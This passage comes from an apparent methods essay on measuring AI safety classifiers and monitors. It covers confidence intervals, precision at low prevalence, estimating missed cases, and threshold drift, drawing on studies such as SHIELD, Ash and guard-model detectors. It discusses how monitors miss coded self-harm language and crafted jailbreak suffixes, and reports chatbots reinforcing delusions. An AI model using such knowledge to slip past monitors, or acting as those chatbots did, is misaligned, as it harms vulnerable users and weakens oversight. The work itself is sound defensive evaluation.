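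The test set was also small. It held 30% of the 2,959 labels, which is about 890, or 110 for each of the eight behaviours, and the paper reports that several behaviours had few positives. If a behaviour had 22 positives and a detector found 17 of them, the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity would run from 57% to 90%, yet that behaviour would still count for an eighth of the macro average. The average also hides a weak result for claims of emotion, where all four detectors had an F1 between 0.526 and 0.576.

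The cascade beats the judge by 0.02 in F1, but the paper gives no confidence interval for that lead. Its interval for the difference in mean average precision between the neural network and the linear model runs from −0.064 to 0.054. The difference between the cascade and the judge may be less uncertain because they share many decisions. Even so, a lead of 0.02 could easily be due to chance, while the saving in judge calls is much better established.

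### Confidence intervals when nearly everything is right

Suppose a classifier catches all ten harmful conversations in a test. If the conversations are independent and the classifier's true sensitivity is s, the probability of this result is s¹⁰. The exact 95% interval excludes every value of s for which that probability is below 2.5%, so its lower end is 0.025^(1/10) = 0.69. The result is therefore compatible with a classifier that misses three in ten harmful conversations.

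For n correct out of n, the lower end is 0.025^(1/n). The table compares it with the interval for a test in which the classifier catches 90%, using a formula given below:

| Harmful conversations | Lower bound if all are caught | Interval if 90% are caught |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 69% | 60–98% |
| 20 | 83% | 70–97% |
| 50 | 93% | 79–96% |
| 100 | 96% | 83–94% |
| 200 | 98% | 85–93% |
| 1,000 | 99.6% | 88–92% |

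The bootstrap is misleading for perfect results. Its simplest interval, the percentile interval, covers the middle 95% of the results from many resamples. If all ten observed decisions are correct, every decision in every resample is correct too, so the interval runs from 100% to 100%.

Gautam and colleagues tested whether their tool's scores could separate ten runs of a safety-trained model from ten runs of a version with its refusals removed. Five of the twelve AUROCs they report have a 95% interval of [1.000, 1.000].

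The same argument as before gives a valid lower bound for AUROC. Pairing each run of the safe model at random with a different run of the altered one gives ten independent pairs. If the true AUROC is A, the probability that all ten are in the right order is A¹⁰. Perfect separation requires every possible pair to be in the right order, not just these ten, so its probability is at most A¹⁰, which is below 2.5% for any A under 0.69. The interval should therefore be 0.69 to 1.

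This bound is cautious, because the probability of perfect separation is below A¹⁰ for most score distributions. Some distributions do reach the bound, however. If 31% of the altered model's runs scored safer than every run of the safe model, AUROC would be 0.69, and a sample of ten altered-model runs would include none of these cases about 2.5% of the time. An AUROC of 0.69 is still well above 0.5, so it would support Gautam and colleagues' conclusion that the tool responds to the difference between the models. The interval applies only to new runs of the same eight scenarios.

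### SHIELD and its shared prompts

In *Detecting and Preventing Harmful Behaviors in AI Companions*, Ben-Zion, Raffelhüschen and colleagues (2025) tested SHIELD, a supervisory language model instructed to step in when a companion chatbot's reply encourages, for example, over-attachment or social isolation. The researchers sent 100 synthetic prompts to each of five chatbots. Two attempts failed, leaving 498 single-round conversations. A senior author with experience as a psychotherapist labelled 64 of these conversations as concerning.

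SHIELD caught 38 of the 64 concerning conversations, a sensitivity of 59.4% (95% interval 47.1% to 70.5%). It wrongly intervened in 22 of the 433 appropriate conversations, a specificity of 94.9% (92.4% to 96.6%). The interval for sensitivity is more than five times as wide, mainly because there were far fewer concerning conversations. The data are compatible with SHIELD missing half of them or less than a third.

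Ben-Zion and colleagues used the Wilson interval, as does the last column of the table above. For an observed share p̂ of n cases, it is

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. Unlike the bootstrap, it does not collapse when p̂ is 1. For ten out of ten it starts at 72%, slightly above the exact bound.

The formula assumes independent cases, but most of the 100 prompts appear five times, once for each chatbot. If SHIELD misses one chatbot's reply to a prompt, it may well miss similar replies from the others. GPT-4.1 alone gave 16 concerning replies, so the 64 concerning replies came from at least 16 different prompts, and perhaps not many more.

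A common correction divides the number of cases by the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of cases per group and ρ is the correlation between decisions in the same group. Suppose that the 64 conversations came from 20 prompts, 3.2 on average, with a correlation of 0.5. The design effect would be 2.1, so the 64 conversations would be worth about 30 independent ones. The interval would then run from 42% to 75%.

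A developer with the full data can avoid the assumption about ρ by bootstrapping whole prompts instead of conversations. Akpinar and colleagues did this with their groups when comparing the linear model with the neural network. With only a few groups, though, the bootstrap is unreliable and usually gives intervals that are too narrow. New prompts would add more information than having more chatbots reply to the old ones.

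The paper describes no development set for SHIELD's instructions. The researchers compared three versions of the instructions, and four language models to run them, on the same 498 conversations. The main result comes from the version and model with the highest F1 in these comparisons, and the paper does not say whether the researchers had chosen them beforehand. If they chose them afterwards, the reported sensitivity of 59.4% is probably somewhat too high. The other versions and models had sensitivities between 0% and 50%, so at least part of the lead is probably real.

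SHIELD also shows why a report has to account for every case. According to the paper, a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, matched the main one because each left 26 concerning conversations (5.2% of 498). But another table gives the smaller model a sensitivity of 50.0%, compared with 59.4% for the main one. The smaller model's published figures are all consistent if it caught 26 of the 64 concerning conversations, missed 26 and gave no usable decision on the other 12. In that case, the sensitivity excludes those 12, while the 5.2% figure counts them as caught. If they count as misses, the smaller model's sensitivity is 41%.

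### What to report

Medical researchers already have checklists for reporting such tests. STARD 2015, available from the EQUATOR Network, asks for the definition of each cutoff and the reason for it, "distinguishing prespecified from exploratory". PRIDASE, the dental guideline mentioned earlier, makes the same distinction. Most of the other items also carry over to safety classifiers:

| STARD item | Equivalent for a safety classifier |
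|---|---|
| Cutoffs (12a) | The threshold, the data it came from and the date on which the developer fixed it |
| What the people assigning the diagnosis knew (13b) | Whether annotators could see the classifier's scores |
| Indeterminate results and missing data (15, 16) | The number of failed or unreadable outputs in each class, and how they were counted |
| Intended sample size (18) | The planned number of harmful and harmless conversations and of separate scenarios |
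| Flow of participants (19) | How many conversations the generator wrote, and how many the developer removed or relabelled at each step |
| Severity of disease and alternative diagnoses (21a, 21b) | The kinds of attack and of harmless conversation in the set |
| Cross-tabulation (23) | The four counts of the confusion table |
| Accuracy and its precision (24) | Error rates with intervals that allow for shared scenarios |

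*The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, 2025) extends STARD to AI, with 18 items added or changed after consultation with more than 240 people. The checklist keeps STARD's wording on cutoffs. It also covers how the developers built the test, including any training, validation, testing and external evaluation, with the sample size of each. Readers can then see whether the developers used a "validation set" to choose a threshold or to measure the result.

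Reviewers use the QUADAS tools to judge other people's studies. QUADAS-2 includes the question "If a threshold was used, was it prespecified?" Whiting, Tomlinson and colleagues published a revised tool, *QUADAS-3*, in February 2026. According to the University of Bristol's outline, reviewers first describe the ideal study for their question, then judge each selected accuracy estimate for risk of bias in four areas: participants, the test, the target condition and the analysis.

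Judging each estimate separately makes sense for safety classifiers, because one paper can report both a sound AUROC and a sensitivity inflated by the choice of threshold. STARD's reporting items also include a registration number and a link to the study protocol. For a safety classifier, the equivalent is a dated public copy of the threshold, the definition of harm and the analysis plan, posted before anyone scores the test set.

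## Checking a classifier on real conversations

Half the examples in a contrast set are often harmful, but harm is much rarer in real traffic. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. Even if a classifier had the same sensitivity and specificity on both kinds of data, most of its flags in real traffic would be wrong.

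### Precision when harm is rare

Bayes' rule gives the probability that a flagged conversation is harmful:

P(harmful | flagged) = P(flagged | harmful) × P(harmful) / P(flagged).

The first term on the right is sensitivity and the second is prevalence. Flags come from both harmful and harmless conversations, so

P(flagged) = sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence).

Substituting this gives the formula for precision in the first section. If sensitivity and specificity are both 90% and half the conversations are harmful, precision is 0.45/(0.45 + 0.05) = 90%. If only one in a hundred is harmful, precision falls to 0.009/(0.009 + 0.099) = 8.3%. At that rate, out of 10,000 conversations, the classifier flags 90 of the 100 harmful ones and 990 of the 9,900 harmless ones.

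A flag multiplies the odds that a conversation is harmful by sensitivity/(1 − specificity), which is 9 here. Odds of 1 to 1 become 9 to 1, and odds of 1 to 99 become 1 to 11.

The table gives precision for a classifier that catches 90% of harmful conversations:

| False-positive rate | 50% harmful | 1% harmful | 0.1% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 8.3% | 0.9% |
| 1% | 98.9% | 48% | 8.3% |
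| 0.1% | 99.9% | 90% | 47% |

When harm is rare, precision depends mostly on the false-positive rate. Suppose 1% of conversations are harmful, and a classifier catches 90% of them with a false-positive rate of 10%. Its precision is 8.3%. Catching every harmful conversation would raise precision only to 9.2%. Lowering the false-positive rate to 1% instead would raise it to 48%.

A second classifier that checks the flagged conversations can also raise precision. If both classifiers have 90% sensitivity and specificity and make independent errors, two flags multiply the odds that a conversation is positive by 81. Precision at 1% prevalence is then 45%, though combined sensitivity falls to 81%.

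### The low end of the ROC curve

AUROC is the average sensitivity over all false-positive rates from 0 to 1, with equal weight for each. The range below 1%, which matters most when harm is rare, can contribute at most 0.01 to it. Partial AUROC covers only the low end. Let S(f) be the sensitivity at false-positive rate f. Then

(1/b) ∫₀ᵇ S(f) df

is the average sensitivity for false-positive rates up to b. Even here, the range from 1% to 10% has nine times the weight of the range below 1% if b is 0.1.

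Log-scaled AUROC gives equal weight to every tenfold change in the false-positive rate. As an average, it is

(1/ln(b/a)) ∫ₐᵇ S(f) df/f.

In Anthropic's 2025 paper *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues used this measure, with a = 0.001 and b = 0.1, to compare activation probes and partly retrained language models as detectors of requests for help with biological weapons. They wanted to compare the detectors at false-positive rates low enough for a real service, where they considered ordinary AUROC unreliable and sensitivity at a single false-positive rate too noisy. With 1,000 harmless conversations, for instance, a false-positive rate of 0.1% depends on one conversation.

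Two invented classifiers show how much the choice of measure matters:

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity at false-positive rates below 1% | 60% | 20% |
| Sensitivity from 1% to 10% | 60% | 60% |
| Sensitivity above 10% | 90% | 99% |
| AUROC | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Partial AUROC up to 10%, as an average | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Log-scaled AUROC from 0.1% to 10%, as an average | 0.60 | 0.40 |

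Classifier B has the higher AUROC, but A would be better for most services where harm is rare. Log-scaled AUROC values aren't comparable with ordinary ones, because random scores give about 0.02 on the log scale and 0.5 on the ordinary one. Cunningham and colleagues expected far fewer false positives from typical users than in their test, because many of their harmless test cases were borderline prompts.

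Some classifiers are not usable at low false-positive rates. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) describes a guard model that reasons before it answers and gives 99.8% of cases a score at one of the two extremes. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it kept only about a tenth of its sensitivity, because almost no scores fell in between, where a threshold could go.

### Estimating how many cases the classifier missed

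Reviewers who read a random sample of flagged conversations can estimate precision. When harm is rare, they can also estimate the false-positive rate, because the number of harmless conversations is close to the total, which the operator knows. They cannot estimate sensitivity, because every missed case is among the unflagged conversations, which they haven't read.

The remedy is to sample both groups. Suppose the classifier flags N₁ conversations and leaves N₀ unflagged, and reviewers find harmful shares p₁ and p₀ in random samples of the two. The estimated sensitivity is

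N₁p₁ / (N₁p₁ + N₀p₀).

*Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012) describes this method for document searches, and notes that the estimate is slightly biased because it is a ratio.

When harm is rare, estimating sensitivity requires a lot of reviewing. In 100,000 conversations with 1% harm, the classifier with 90% sensitivity and specificity flags 10,800 and leaves 89,200, including 100 harmful ones. A sample of 500 unflagged conversations would contain 0.56 harmful ones on average, and none 57% of the time. If reviewers find none, the estimated sensitivity is 100%. If they find one, it stands for about 178 missed conversations, and the estimate falls to about 84%. To find ten missed cases, they would have to read about 8,900 unflagged conversations, which would take about 450 hours at three minutes each.

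Stratified sampling reduces the reading needed by sampling conversations that are more likely to be harmful at a higher rate. Suppose 80 of the 100 missed cases are among the 9,200 unflagged conversations with scores just below the threshold, and the other 20 are among the remaining 80,000. Reviewers read 2,300 from the first group and 4,000 from the second. Each harmful conversation they find in the first group counts as 4, because they read a quarter of that group, and each one they find in the second counts as 20. The estimated number of missed cases has a standard error of about 25. A simple random sample of 6,300 conversations would have a standard error of 36, and would need to be twice as large to match the stratified sample.

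With these weights, poor grouping scores make the method less efficient but don't bias the estimated number of missed cases, as *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) points out. In a test on business interviews, where few paragraphs were about wages, *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) found that estimates of recall varied less than half as much with weighted stratified samples as with random ones.

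Online platforms already measure rare violations this way. Thompson, Yang and Farooq describe Pinterest's system in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026). Every day it samples views of content, giving widely seen and risky items a higher chance of selection, and then corrects for the unequal chances. Risk scores affect an item's chance of selection but never exclude it, so the results stay comparable when Pinterest changes its enforcement thresholds. Meta also samples more heavily where violations are common, but says very rare violations still require very large samples.

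Pinterest uses a language model to label the sampled items, which saves human work but can cause large errors when harm is rare. If 0.1% of conversations are harmful and the model labels 0.5% of the harmless ones as harmful, the measured prevalence will be about 0.6%. People therefore need to check the positive labels and a sample of the negative ones.

### A study of 20,000 mental-health sessions

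In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm (called "risk" below) in real sessions with Ash, a mental-health chatbot made by Slingshot AI. Ash has two safeguards. The chatbot can give crisis resources, such as a hotline number, and a separate classifier reads the user's messages and displays a banner with such resources when it detects risk.

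The researchers looked for cases the classifier had missed by running a language-model judge four times on each of 20,000 randomly sampled sessions. Clinicians then reviewed the sessions the judge had flagged but the classifier had not. In the September batch, a session counted as flagged if one of the four runs flagged it. This produced more false positives than the clinicians could keep up with, so the December batch required flags from three of the four runs.

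| | September 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Judge runs needed for a flag | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Flagged by the judge | 576 | 224 |
| Also detected by the classifier | 300 | 156 |
| Reviewed by clinicians | 276 | 68 |
| Confirmed as risk | 45 | 35 |
| Confirmed, with no crisis resources given | 3 | 0 |

In September, 318 of the 576 flagged sessions had only one or two flags, so the stricter rule would have removed more than half. None of the 318 was a confirmed case in which the user got no crisis resources. This supports the change, but the stricter judge could still miss risk, because the chatbot may have given resources to at-risk users in sessions that the judge would no longer flag.

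The study set out to measure the share of clinician-confirmed risk sessions in which neither safeguard gave crisis resources. The paper reports a failure rate of 3/800, or 0.38%, but the 800 sessions combine flags from two different thresholds and include many without any risk. The table has 80 confirmed sessions, all missed by the classifier, which gives a rate of 3/80, or 3.75%. If the 456 sessions that the classifier detected were also all genuine, the rate would be 3/536, or 0.56%.

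These figures cover only sessions that the judge flagged. To check the rest, clinicians reviewed 600 sessions drawn at random from all 20,000, without knowing the judge's or the classifier's results. They found risk in six. At the December threshold, the judge flagged all six and five others, which gives a sensitivity of 100%, a specificity of 99.2% (589/594) and a precision of 54.5% (6/11). The chatbot had given crisis resources in all six.

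The researchers used the rule of three to put an upper bound on the failure rate. If a share r of all sessions were failures, a random sample of n sessions would contain none with probability (1 − r)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−rn). This equals 5% when rn is about 3, so the 95% upper bound on r is 3/n, or 0.5% for 600 sessions.

The 0.5% bound is a share of all sessions, most of which contain no risk, so the safeguards could fail in a much larger share of risk sessions. If 1% of sessions contain risk, as in the sample, failures in 0.5% of all sessions would be failures in half of the risk sessions. The bound would also allow up to 100 failures in 20,000 sessions, compared with the three that the study found.

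Sensitivity is calculated only from the risk sessions, and the sample contained only six. The 95% interval for the judge's sensitivity therefore runs from 54.1% to 100%, so the judge could be missing almost half of such sessions. The judge would have to catch 36 out of 36 risk sessions to raise the lower end of the interval to 90%. At 1% prevalence, clinicians would need to read about 3,600 random sessions to find that many.

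Stamatis and colleagues also estimate that there were between 3 and 5.5 failures in the 20,000 sessions, by dividing the three they found by the judge's sensitivity of 100% or 54.1%. This assumes the judge is as likely to detect a failure as any other risk session. But if a user's language was too indirect for the classifier and the chatbot, the judge probably found it harder to recognise too, so the true number could be higher. All the sessions came from users who had agreed to share data for research, and these users may differ from others. Four of the six authors work for the company that makes Ash.

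### Microsoft's detectors on outside conversations

Akpinar and colleagues tested their four detectors of risky chatbot behaviour on conversations outside their synthetic data. One source, AICompanionBench, contains excerpts from conversations with the companion chatbot Replika that users had posted on Reddit. Another, DelusionEval, comes from 18 people who reported delusions and psychological harm linked to their chatbot use. The researchers ran their detectors on 177 published chatbot replies from this group's conversations and 6,237 from longer transcripts.

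| Detector | Precision, 177 DelusionEval replies | Precision, AICompanionBench | Replies flagged, DelusionEval transcripts | Replies flagged, WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 65.6% | 38.1% | 37.8% | 3.2% |
| Neural network | 67.9% | – | 32.7% | 3.8% |
| Judge | 88.4% | – | 21.5% | 0.4% |
| Cascade | 96.6% | 76.3% | 14.9% | 1.5% |

The cascade, in which the judge checks the linear model's flags, had the highest precision wherever the researchers measured it. The AICompanionBench figures are rough because they come from a weighted sample of 100 flags and cover only six of the eight behaviours.

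None of these results measures sensitivity. People checked flagged replies from DelusionEval and AICompanionBench, but not a sample of the replies that no detector flagged. For WildChat, the paper gives only the share of replies flagged. The researchers could have calculated the share of confirmed cases that each detector found, but this would only give an upper limit on sensitivity, because it leaves out cases that all the detectors missed.

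*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) uses stretches of conversation selected because they contained the behaviours being studied, so its flag rates do not show how common those behaviours are in ordinary use. GPT-4o had written most of the original replies, and 86.2% of those replies counted as delusional in the relevant categories. When the researchers had GPT-4o answer the same messages again, the rate fell to 50.3%. They expected a fall because they had picked conversations that had gone badly.

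Precision would also be lower in ordinary traffic, where the behaviours are rarer. The detectors judged each of the 177 replies for eight behaviours, and 91 of these 1,416 reply-behaviour pairs received a flag from at least one detector. If 5% of the pairs were truly positive, then by Bayes' rule, with the same error rates and a prevalence of 0.1%, the linear model's precision would fall from 65.6% to about 4%, and the cascade's from 96.6% to about 35%.

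The paper reports that the cascade flagged 1.5% of WildChat replies, but this figure may be too high. The judge alone flagged 0.4%, and the cascade should never flag more replies than the judge. The paper also reports that the cascade flagged no single behaviour in more than 0.2% of replies. Eight behaviours could add up to 1.5% only if nearly all of them were close to 0.2% and they almost never occurred in the same reply.

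AICompanionBench revealed a gap in the synthetic training data, from which the researchers had excluded requests for role-play. Replika's users often role-play, and its replies contain stage directions between asterisks. The judge flagged 26.7% of the replies for claiming a physical body. Stage directions appeared in 77.1% of the flagged replies and 25.1% of the unflagged ones. The judge may have taken fiction literally, or the trained models may have missed real claims written in a style absent from their training data. Only human labels could show which explanation is right. The synthetic test set also left out role-play, so it could not have revealed the problem.

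### What each kind of data can test

Akpinar and colleagues defend synthetic validation because it protects users' privacy. The usual way to check a deployed classifier is to read the conversations it flags, which exposes users' messages to strangers. Developers can avoid this by testing the classifier on synthetic conversations and published collections, although the researchers warn that its probabilities may not remain accurate on real traffic.

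Synthetic data also provide enough examples of rare harm. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts, so reviewers would have to read about 200,000 random messages to find 100 of them. OpenAI therefore supplements its measurements of real traffic with tests made of especially difficult cases, and says that error rates on these tests do not represent average use. With constructed pairs, a developer can also change one feature at a time, whereas two real conversations usually differ in many ways.

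But developers cannot write test cases for language they haven't thought of. One Ash user invented a code of shapes, symbols and colours for self-harm and its urgency. When the user later wrote only in this code, the classifier did not flag the messages, although the chatbot interpreted them correctly and gave crisis resources. Existing test sets can also become too easy. On two of the four test sets that Stamatis and colleagues used, every chatbot scored almost perfectly, so the results could not show which was safer.

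The privacy argument is weakest for false positives, because an operator can count flags without anyone reading a conversation. False positives cannot outnumber flags, so if a classifier flags 1% of traffic and harm is rare, its false-positive rate is at most about 1%. Real traffic also has plenty of harmless conversations, which makes it the better source for measuring false positives. Measuring sensitivity to known kinds of attack usually requires constructed or deliberately collected cases. Reviewers still need a smaller random sample of real conversations, from users who have agreed to the review, to look for harms that the constructed cases leave out.

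Combining the two sources in one AUROC would bring back the problem that harmful and harmless conversations differ in origin. The developer should instead use the same threshold for both sources and report the false-positive rate on real conversations separately from the sensitivity on each kind of attack.

### Resetting the threshold for deployment

Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, tested how detectors that read a language model's internal signals perform on real prompts when their thresholds are set on curated ones. They set the threshold for one detector, MTK, to flag 5% of harmless prompts, using 200 from Dolly, a collection of ordinary instructions. MTK then flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of real users' prompts from the ToxicChat collection, depending on the language model it was reading.

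The small calibration set does not explain the high false-positive rate. The researchers calculated that chance alone would rarely produce a rate above about 9%, and they found fewer false positives when they set thresholds on equally small samples of ToxicChat. When they reset the threshold on about 1,000 ToxicChat prompts and tested it on 500 others, the rate was between 3.2% and 5.4%. Resetting the threshold also lowered sensitivity. With Llama 2, MTK's average detection rate over twelve families of attack fell from 96.5% to 57.0%. The 96.5% was measured with the old threshold, which flagged 23.6% of real prompts, so it was never the detection rate at 5% false positives.

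Suppose an operator wants a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The operator draws 20,000 random conversations from recent traffic and sets the threshold so that it flags 20 harmless ones. Only the highest scores affect this threshold, so reviewers can read down from the highest-scoring conversation until they find the 21st harmless one, and use its score as the threshold.

Skipping the review can make the threshold far too strict. If 0.1% of the traffic is harmful, the sample contains about 20 harmful conversations, and a good classifier will give most of them very high scores. An operator who treats the whole sample as harmless would use up nearly all of the 20 allowed flags on real attacks. The threshold would then be higher than the scores of almost all harmless conversations and many attacks.

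The operator then freezes the threshold and applies it to a fresh random sample, preferably from a later week. In another 20,000 conversations, the classifier should flag about 21 harmless ones. A count of 15 or 30 would not be surprising, but 100 would mean that the new conversations differ from the old ones.

The fresh test is necessary because statistical guarantees assume that new cases resemble the old ones. *ConformalGuard* (2026), which deals with phishing emails, controls the share of legitimate messages flagged, provided that old and new messages are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) proves a bound for a threshold that flags at most a share q of m independent harmless cases. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true false-positive rate is at most

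q + √(ln(2/δ)/(2m)).

For q = 1%, m = 1,000 and δ = 5%, this bound is 5.3%, much looser than the 1.7% from the Beta distribution in the section on thresholds. Neither calculation accounts for a change in the kind of conversation.

*Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) shows how badly such a change can affect a threshold. Its detector compares texts to find dangerous replies from AI agents. The threshold produced no false alarms on 192 harmless replies from each of two models. On 192 new ones with different request templates and source formats, it wrongly flagged 7.8% for one model and 35.9% for the other. For the first model, the stricter threshold also caught only one of 19 dangerous replies, down from 11.

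After resetting a threshold, the operator therefore has to measure sensitivity again for each kind of attack. Tehabsim and colleagues found that MTK applied to Llama 2 had an AUROC of 0.942 on attacks that add a crafted suffix to a harmful request. At the reset threshold, with 5.4% false positives, it caught only 11.4% of these attacks. A slightly lower threshold, with 7.6% false positives, would have caught them all, because their scores were bunched just below the reset threshold. With Llama 3, MTK's AUROC on these attacks was 0.918, but it caught only 0.2% of them.
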